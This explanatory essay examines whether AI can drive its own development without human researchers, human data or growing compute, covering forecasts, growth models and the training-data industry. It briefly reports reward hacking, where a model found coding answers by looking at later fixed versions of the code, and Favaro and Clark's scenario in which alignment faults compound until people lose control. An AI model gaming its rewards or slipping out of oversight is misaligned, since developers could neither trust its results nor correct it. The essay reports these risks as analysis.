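# Whether AI can improve itself without human-led research and continued compute investment

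## How AI models are made and what it would mean for one to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make a better AI system, which then helps more with the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. For decades it was mainly a subject for philosophy and speculation about the far future, but it has since become a practical matter. In the June 2026 Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing most of the company's new code and could carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person. OpenAI has published similar accounts of its own research. How far this process can go by itself is disputed. AI companies employ researchers, gather data that people have made, and spend heavily on chips. A model that took over one of these contributions might still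 need the other two.

### From raw text to a released model

A model such as Claude is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs improve. Staff do the work around that program, which Anthropic divides into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, working out what to try next).

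Developers start making an AI model by collecting text, code and images from the public web, licensing books and archives, and paying specialists to write problems with worked answers. People decide which sources to use and what counts as good material. Trillions of words are too many for people to read, so software removes duplicates and smaller AI models grade the documents. AI models also write some of the data, which is called synthetic data. Most of the computation at this stage comes from running the models that grade and write.

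Before paying for a large training run, researchers test their ideas on small models. They change the mix of data, the layout of the network or the training procedure, see whether the small model improves, and extrapolate to full size. The computing power used for these experiments is called experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is often a large part of a laboratory's total compute. Successful experiments raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. For example, the paper reports that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

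AI agents, meaning models that can run programs and work on a task unattended, now do much of the routine work of developing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams there had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents handled much of the troubleshooting. Humans still largely decide which experiments to run on the available chips. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, even though it has an incentive to promote Claude's abilities.

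Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model goes through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way. For a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far), pretraining can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. People set the size, budget and data beforehand and watch for faults. AI agents help keep the computing systems running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag within about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three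 days.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what people ask. Post-training makes it useful by teaching it from examples of good answers and from people's choices between pairs of answers. The model also practises by reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace with tools and a scoring rule, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score comes from a verifier, which may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. The human data used in post-training therefore includes instructions, ratings and scoring rules, whereas pretraining uses mostly text that people wrote for other reasons. AI models also supply some of the post-training data by writing tasks and grading answers, and a new model can learn to imitate a stronger model's outputs, which is called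 distillation. Reinforcement learning uses chips both to generate a large number of attempts and to train the model on them.

Developers evaluate the model throughout this process, and more formally towards the end. Staff and outside testers put it through benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Models do some of the marking; Anthropic, for instance, uses one copy of Claude to judge whether another has succeeded in a coding session. Developers then need a way to tell when the marker is wrong. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), a report for Der Spiegel, includes an interview with Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI. Yang regards verification as the real gap between present systems and autonomous ones. He says that if a system cannot tell whether its own invention is any good, self-improvement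 may stop after one round.

People decide whether to release a model. OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". After release, the company needs computing power to run the model, called inference compute, which customers pay for. The company uses their money, along with investors', to buy chips for the next round of development.

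The same inference compute can run the model as a research worker that helps develop later models. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, though this is a count of effort, and an agent's day is not necessarily worth a person's. A model can do this work without ever being released to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that unreleased models were behind the company's recent speed-up.

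### What goes in, and what can hold it up

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI development in two steps. First, human labour, AI capabilities, experimental compute and inference compute produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, training compute and data then produce a more capable model, which feeds back into the first step. Capital funds both steps. If AI raises output, some of the extra income can be spent on more chips and data, creating a second, slower feedback loop through the economy.

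Whether a shortage of one input limits progress depends on how well other inputs can substitute for it. Suppose a laboratory doubles its supply of ideas but has the same chips to test them on. If it was already testing as many ideas as the chips allowed, the main result is more ideas waiting to be tested, though the laboratory would gain something by testing the better ones first. Economists call inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. Anthropic ran into a small example of this when Claude began producing code faster than people could read it, and human review became the slow part.

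Any of the inputs could be the bottleneck. Agents may help with some parts of research but lack the taste that others require, so the laboratory would have to wait for people to do those parts. Good data may run short. Or the laboratory may have excellent agents but too little inference compute to run many of them.

### One phrase, three meanings

In his original argument, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The machine's ability to design better machines follows from its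 definition, but Good's certainty about the explosion depends on a further assumption that better machines will keep finding improvements fast enough.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised it in the 2000s and may have coined it. In a 2007 text he applied it to a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself, and expected true recursive self-improvement only after such a system had gained considerable general intelligence. He was describing a program that edits its own code. This description fits present-day models badly, because most of their abilities reside in their weights, and nobody knows how to edit those directly to make a generally better model. For Claude, improving itself would mean producing a successor by going through the pipeline again, which requires chips.

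People now use the phrase in at least three ways. In a note published by METR, two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorted out who means what:

- Any feedback from AI to the making of AI. The note lists the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk under this use.
- Feedback strong enough that growth becomes faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, reserves the phrase for this.
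- Full autonomy, as in Favaro and Clark's essay, where the phrase refers to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

The press often uses the phrase in its loosest sense. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to Anthropic's remark that AI was helping to speed up AI research, which has been true to some degree for years. Favaro and Clark, in contrast, write that their strict version has not arrived and is not inevitable. The technical literature is similarly muddled. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu survey 1,250 papers and complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate very different ambitions, from having a model revise its own answer to having it conduct AI research.

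Companies also use tests that fall between these definitions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one from Anthropic's safety policy. To pass, capabilities must progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more compute. A laboratory could pass by speeding up once and then holding steady, which would not meet Lambert's definition. It could also pass with people in charge throughout, which would not meet Favaro and Clark's.

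Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, prefers the terms weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron tools helped smiths make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Recursion is strong when the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which Ball thinks has never happened. Ball concedes that "weak" can mislead, since weak recursion may still bring very fast progress. Evidence from late 2026 indicates that recursion at the leading laboratories is weak. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

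### Why full automation need not mean acceleration

Because the phrase is now used so loosely, Cunningham and colleagues avoid it as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up while outside inputs (human labour, training compute and so on) do not grow. They distinguish this from automatability, the point at which AI can make technical improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Good moves from automatability to self-sustaining acceleration without separating the two.

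AI could do all of a laboratory's research and progress could still slow down. In a hypothetical laboratory, AI agents have replaced every researcher, and the stock of chips never changes. The agents take 12 months to double the efficiency of the laboratory's algorithms. Each doubling lets them do one and a half times as much research a month, but the next doubling requires twice as much research because the easier discoveries have already been made. The second doubling therefore takes 16 months, and the third takes about 21.

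If each doubling instead needs only a quarter more research than the one before, and everything else stays the same, the second doubling takes 10 months and the third a little over 8, so the laboratory's progress accelerates. The staffing is the same in both cases. The difference is whether the agents improve faster than the problems get harder, which has to be measured.

Progress can also accelerate without full automation. A laboratory might keep its thousand researchers and hire no more, while better AI tools made each year's progress faster than the last. This would count as self-sustaining acceleration, because the definition allows human labour as long as it doesn't grow. Progress that sped up only because the laboratory kept buying more chips would not count.

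Neither kind of acceleration has to last. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change over time, so a laboratory could accelerate for a while and then be held back by a shortage. They use the term "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

### Three kinds of independence

Favaro and Clark forecast that the trend leads, "given enough compute", to a system that builds its own successor. Self-improvement in their strict sense does not need human researchers, but it still needs chips. If it happens, they expect the pace of progress to depend on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. Whether AI can improve itself without human-led research is therefore a separate question from whether it can do so without continued compute investment, and a yes to one does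 not settle the other.

| Progress without… | What would have to happen | What AI might still need |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | AI chooses the goals and experiments, judges the results and trains the successor | Human data and a growing supply of chips |
| New human data | Models learn from their own output, from experiments and from verifiers, on top of what people have already written | Researchers to design the tasks and scoring rules, and chips to generate the attempts |
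| Growing compute spending | Better algorithms keep raising capabilities on a fixed stock of chips | Researchers, data, and the existing chips with their power and upkeep |

A company whose stock of chips stops growing, unlike one that loses its chips, can train, experiment and run its agents next year on the same scale as this year. Every gain in algorithmic efficiency also lets it do more with those chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham quotes, describe the most favourable case, a "software-only singularity" in which AI systems that do research improve their own algorithms, the same chips can then run more of these systems, and those find further improvements. Even in this case, the company must spend money every year on electricity and on replacing hardware that fails.

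If a loss of funding or electricity made all the chips unavailable, training runs and experiments would stop. So would the AI agents that might have found a way around the shortage, because a model can't run without chips. A partial loss would do less harm. Favaro and Clark write that a sudden fall in the supply of compute or electricity could slow progress sharply and would make further investment more expensive. To escape this last dependence, AI would have to make its own hardware. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving systems for more than three decades, looks forward to that. He described to Schlak a "civilization of machines" in which robots run the tools and factories that build more robots.

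## The view that AI will take over its own development

Some people inside and outside the AI companies expect the human role in AI development to keep shrinking until little or none of it remains. Favaro and Clark argue that AI may come to do the researchers' work if it has enough chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) go further in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that once AI does all of the research, progress might keep speeding up even without more chips.

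### Research as trial and repair

Favaro and Clark compare Claude's progress to the stages of an employee's career at Anthropic. A new employee starts with tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, the employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. Senior staff decide which problems the team should work on. In their account, Claude does specified tasks well and can often find its own method, but it is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

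Favaro and Clark raise an objection to their own view: if choosing the problem matters most, Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive progress on its own. Their main answer is that AI research depends less on brilliant ideas than the objection assumes. A few ideas changed the field, such as the Transformer (the network design behind all current frontier models) and mixture-of-experts models (in which only part of the network works on each input), but such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again", and Claude is good at this work. They cite Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and say that AI is increasingly automating the perspiration.

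This works as long as repairs to the existing design keep producing progress. If further progress required another idea as large as the Transformer, a system that excelled at repairs might not find it. Favaro and Clark admit it is unclear whether present training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems well.

Research taste, the judgement of which problems, experiments and results deserve effort or trust, may also be an ordinary skill that models eventually acquire. Models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and later became good at both. The evidence that taste is improving similarly is narrow, as Favaro and Clark say. They showed Claude models the record of research sessions up to a point where the researcher took a wrong turn. The best model proposed a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November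 2025. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models proposed a better step only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark think progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good judgement about which research directions to choose, because people who no longer write code or run experiments can direct far more of both. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and AI takes over the other 95%, a researcher who only chooses directions can steer 20 times as much work as before. The laboratory would still need enough chips to run 20 times as many experiments, even if they took almost no human time.

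If people must do 5% of the work, a gain of this kind cannot speed up the whole by more than a factor of 20, however fast the rest becomes. This limit is called Amdahl's law. Google encountered a similar limit with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that discovers and improves algorithms. According to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, AlphaEvolve improved one calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's main model, by 23%, which shortened the training by about 1%. Favaro and Clark also discuss Amdahl's law, but they describe the gain from people steering more work as "compounding acceleration". For the gain to compound, the share of work that needs people has to keep falling, or each project that people choose has to yield more than the last.

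### The futures that Favaro and Clark describe

The rising curves of AI progress over the past few years could flatten. More compute and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case the field would have to wait for a new idea. Or chip factories and power grids may be unable to keep up. Favaro and Clark think progress is unlikely to stall, because every capability they can measure has kept to the same curve so far. That is weaker evidence about the ability to choose research goals, for which they have only a few, recent measurements. Even if models never improved beyond their level of June 2026, Favaro and Clark would expect large changes as other businesses adopted them, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

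Favaro and Clark think a middle course is more likely, in which AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, but the parts of its work that had not sped up would hold it back. Anthropic's staff already produce more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Finding and clearing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

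In the third scenario, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build their own successors, and people would mostly oversee and check an expanding "virtual lab". Favaro and Clark are least certain what would happen to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Capable models might solve alignment problems that people have not, or faults that are rare in present models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Favaro and Clark do not think this stage has been reached or is inevitable, but they warn that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

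### Speeding up on a fixed stock of chips

Even in that third scenario, the supply of compute limits progress. Eth and Davidson assume that this supply stops growing on the day AI becomes able to do all AI research. They don't expect that to happen, but the assumption lets them ask whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. By software they mean everything except the chips, including the design of the network, the training methods, the data and the scaffolding (programs around a model that let it use tools or work with other models). They call such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion, which is another name for the "software-only singularity".

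The argument depends on AI being able to replace human researchers completely. Eth and Davidson imagine systems that could do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company, from framing the question to testing the finished model. If people still had to do an essential task, that task would eventually limit the pace of progress. People who believe that human taste or new human data will remain necessary reject this premise.

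A company must also be able to run many of these systems. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model of early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number grows with the size of the training run. Under the usual rule for training language models efficiently, a hundredfold increase in training compute goes with a model about ten times larger, which takes about ten times as much computation to run. The larger stock of chips can therefore run about ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected many millions of copies within a few years.

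Each copy might be a poor substitute for a person, though. If a copy needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Running the copies would also use chips that their experiments need.

The discoveries these AI researchers make must then enlarge or improve the research force. If the discoveries halve the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If they make each copy more capable instead, Eth and Davidson count the improvement as a doubling when it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and speculated that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Efficiency gains also let smaller companies match an older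 frontier model for less money, which is one reason to doubt that useful AI will always need such large investments.

Research must not become harder too quickly. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each new doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the research force has also doubled in the meantime, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so a 30-day doubling is followed by doublings of about 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, the doublings lengthen from 30 days to about 40, 54 and 73.

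Judging by past progress, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so the lower range allows either outcome. Even if progress slowed down, it would be fast at first. With r at 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they compare very roughly to the total rate of improvement in 2025, when companies were also adding chips.

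AI software must also have room to improve. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs around 10^24 operations by adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26. If a person can learn so much with a hundredth of the computation, training methods can probably become much more efficient. But estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits.

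If the number of chips is fixed, a shortage of experiments could hold back software progress. Past improvements in software came while computing power was growing, and they may have owed more to the extra experiments this allowed than to the researchers. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute, that AI researchers could waste fewer experiments on bugs and poor designs, and that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is the main objection from those who expect progress to stay tied to chips and capital, and Eth and Davidson call the question open.

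Training also takes time. If each new generation needs two months in a data centre, even a million AI researchers have to wait for it. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of every efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months. But the part of a gain used to shorten training cannot also be used to improve the model, so software would accelerate less quickly than r alone implies.

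Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion, assuming that AI can already do all of the research, the stock of chips stays fixed and society does not intervene to prevent it. They hesitated to publish a figure because they did not want readers to fixate on it, and they give no date for full automation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, models the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software in more detail.

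### The dates on offer

OpenAI has the most definite timetable. In a livestream in the autumn of 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented two goals: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. By its definition, an intern is a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days.

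OpenAI's promise for March 2028 is less clear. The company describes a system that works "under human supervision", whereas Fortune describes one that could set its own research questions. A system could do both, but one that only pursued its supervisors' questions would fit Favaro and Clark's middle course and leave the hardest part of the work to people. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily justify pursuing a rapid version.

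Anthropic as a company has been less definite. Favaro and Clark's chart of how AI development has changed gives "20XX?" as the date when agents will build and train models themselves. They come closest to a forecast when they extrapolate from the length of task that models can complete, which has been doubling roughly every four months. If that trend continued, tasks that take a person weeks would come within reach in 2027. A model that could complete such tasks might still need someone to decide which ones were worth weeks of work.

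In May 2026 Clark, speaking for himself, went further and put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios reported. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes him describing an outcome in which each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement".

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at an October 2026 round table on the new Gemini 4 Argon model that the company was starting out on recursive self-improvement, with its developers and Gemini working closely together on the next Gemini. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) compared his remarks with the model's safety report, in which Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. That finding came from a survey of only 12 senior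 managers and specialists. The finding is compatible with Brin's remarks if by "recursive self-improvement" he meant only that AI contributes to better AI.

At the end of November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, according to Mathur's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). He gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

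The shortest forecast comes from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed staff at all three for a report in October 2026, and most expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. Press accounts differ on what this meant. iXBT writes of self-improvement in its full form, while IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声* (2026) explains the term as AI helping to build stronger AI, which Brin said was already happening. The forecast is comparable with Clark's, and much earlier, only if the staff meant the full form.

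Each of these positions combines a prediction about people with a separate one about chips.

| Who | What they expect, and when | People | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Clark | Full self-improvement is plausible, with no joint date; Clark alone gives over 60% by the end of 2028 | Move to oversight and checking | Sets the pace |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Supervise the system | Already a limit, and may matter more as other limits ease |
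| Kavukcuoglu, in Mathur | Self-improvement is already raising Gemini's abilities | Keep oversight, to avoid losing control | One of Google's advantages in the race |
| Eth and Davidson | 30–60% chance of a software explosion after full automation, with no date | No longer needed for research | A fixed stock may be enough |

The companies plan to buy more computing power even as they hand research over to AI. OpenAI announced its timetable alongside a $1.4 trillion computing plan, and Mathur reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. According to iXBT, Google DeepMind attributed Argon's better-than-trend results to greater investment and compute, not to acceleration by AI. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the process speeds up when a training team asks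 for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips, but such a quota also uses the company's chips.

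## The view that human researchers and human data will stay necessary

AI companies that plan to automate their research still pay many people to contribute to it. Sceptics expect this to continue for three reasons. People decide what a model should be good at and judge whether a new version is better. Models learn many of their skills from material that people make. And current models may lack abilities that only new human ideas will supply.

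The sceptics don't all agree. Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor sells the work of doctors, lawyers and other experts to AI laboratories, thinks better models will need more human expertise. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is working on an alternative to language models. If language models turn out to be the wrong design, much of the expertise Mercor sells for training them will have little lasting use.

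### Who decides what counts as better

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the evidence supports such forecasts. He accepts that models have become much better at coding and mathematics, but attributes this to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Many of the benchmarks that show the improvement also rely on automatic checks, so a model could keep improving on them without getting better at work that can't be checked this way, such as deciding what to research next.

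Salvaggio quotes a technical survey's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". For code, the signal may be that its tests pass. For a slide presentation, somebody has to define what makes one good before a machine can score it. If that standard is too narrow, more training makes the model better at the wrong thing. Salvaggio doubts that a group of AI agents would detect this problem, because they are copies of one model and tend to converge on the same tasks. He compares them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He thinks a system could get the variety it needs, but not simply by running many copies on tasks that a program can grade.

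Agents tend to persist with a poor plan. Turing Post describes a study in which agents training other models tried a different strategy in only about 2% of cases. Human guidance changed their first plan but did not make them more willing to switch. If later agents behave the same way, it will not be enough for a person to set the direction and then leave.

But people may not have to repeat a judgement once they have made it. If a designer writes down what makes a presentation good, a model can apply that standard to a million presentations. People remain necessary only if such standards keep needing to be replaced, and so far they do. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, and tasks that were hard a year ago become too easy to teach them anything. The dispute is therefore about whether AI can replace the standards itself.

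People may also keep choosing the goals because they want to. For example, OpenAI intends its automated researcher to work under human supervision. Such supervision would keep people in charge, but it would not be evidence that AI research would stop without them.

Salvaggio's argument would be hard to maintain if AI agents given only a broad aim chose their own line of research, dropped it when the results were poor, and produced a model that people found better at tasks no program can grade. Higher scores on coding tests would not weaken the argument.

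### An idea that language models may lack

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris to work on world models. He defines a world model as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Fei-Fei Li, who founded a company in the same field, says language models learn the statistical structure of text, whereas world models learn the structure of space and time, such as how objects respond to force. Another founder, Louis Castricato, quit his studies at Brown University in his eighth year of work on language models. He thought the fundamental research was over and only applications remained.

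All three have start-ups that depend on world models mattering, just as Anthropic and OpenAI depend on language models. Their argument also has a gap, because a language model that is hopeless at controlling a robot might still be good at AI research. Most AI research takes place on computers, where actions have consequences such as a crashed program or a lower error rate, and a language model can learn about those from code and experiment logs.

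Even if progress requires a new design, people may be needed only to supply that one idea. Agents could help build and test world models, and a successful world model might then find the next design without human help. LeCun's view implies a lasting role for human researchers only if AI can't come up with such ideas itself. An AI system that invented the missing design would show that it can. A language model that reliably predicted the results of its actions in unfamiliar physical settings would suggest that no new design is needed.

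Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, quote Andrej Karpathy's observation that language models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". By his account, new abilities can appear without a new design and without anyone programming the strategies. But someone still has to provide the tasks, which at present usually means paying people.

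### What people contribute to training

Post-training has become a large source of progress. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training. The internet had plenty of text for pretraining but no comparable supply of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so companies have had to create most of them.

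Experts write full solutions with explanations, compare answers and mark errors. They also design tasks for training environments and write rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain and how much each item is worth. Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

Much of this work consists of finding questions that a model gets wrong. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model answer incorrectly, then correct its answer. Mercor has more than 100,000 people in its network and pays an average of $111 an hour. It offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150, while the average AI trainer in the wider industry earns about $31. Mercor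 says it pays out more than $4 million a day, which would buy about 36,000 hours of work at its average rate.

A developer can post-train a model without buying human data. *RL Environments* cites estimates by Nathan Lambert that post-training cost more than $50 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, with a team of about 200 people, and more than $1 million for Tulu 3, an academic project that bought no human data. These are rough estimates of the total cost, and Tulu 3 was not trying to match frontier models. It also still relied on human data, because its underlying model had already learned from human text.

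### Making one training environment

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide presentations. The developer asks a data supplier for a training environment, and the supplier hires people who make presentations for a living, such as management consultants and designers. The consultants add knowledge of what a client would accept to the engineers' knowledge of how the software works.

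The engineers build a copy of PowerPoint in which the model can click, type and open files. Kourabi and Patel report that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. One copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks, which lowers the cost per task.

An expert then writes a task and the rubric for grading it. The task might give the model a spreadsheet of sales figures and ask for ten slides for a company's board. A program can check some rubric items, such as whether the totals are right. For others, such as whether the slides are easy to follow, another model reads the presentation and applies the rubric.

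Next, the supplier checks whether a model could cheat on the task. In some coding tasks, a model has found the answer by looking at later versions of the code, where a programmer had already fixed the fault. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to it was the most important mark of quality. One founder said preventing it took many rounds of checking. A second expert may also attempt the task without seeing the answer, to make sure it can be solved.

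A training task must be difficult, but the model has to succeed at it sometimes. The model attempts the task perhaps 64 times and learns from the differences between better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, which gives one or two successes in 64 attempts. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task and move on to a harder one.

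Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A lab that wants to keep an environment from its competitors pays four or five times as much.

The computing cost per task may be similar. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per training run, each using 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. The price of the task is then between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. Mechanize sells training environments and uses this calculation to argue for more expensive ones. If a laboratory's own computing cost were $3 per million tokens, the five runs would cost $480 in total, and the task's share would rise to between 29% and 81%.

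So it is hard to say what fraction of post-training is human work, even when measured by spending. The price of a task also covers the supplier's profit, its engineers and any AI it used, so the experts' share is smaller than these percentages.

### How large the data industry is

Market estimates roughly agree on the size of the industry, but they count different things. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market That Makes LLMs*, a summary of a March 2026 market report, puts outside spending on data for training, evaluating and deploying AI models at about $9.3 billion in 2026 and forecasts about $21.5 billion by 2031. *Feeding the machine* says there are no good statistics and gives a rough estimate, from investors and people in the industry, of more than $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies. *The economic impact of the data annotation industry*, an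 Oxford Economics study commissioned by Scale AI, one of the suppliers, estimates the American market alone at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024.

The revenues of individual companies offer a partial check. Mercor's are the best documented. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report, based on one of the company's financial documents, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. According to the same report, 91% came from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude). Inc. Russia reports that revenue at a smaller rival, Micro1, grew from $100 million to $500 million a year in eight months. Sacra's *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure* has estimates for several others.

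| Supplier | Approximate yearly revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion, at the rate of June 2026 | 茄子 |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion, at the rate of April 2026 | Sacra |
| Surge AI | Close to $1 billion, as of January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Micro1 | $500 million, in 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| Turing | $300 million, undated | Sacra |
| AfterQuery | $100 million, at the rate of April 2026 | Sacra |

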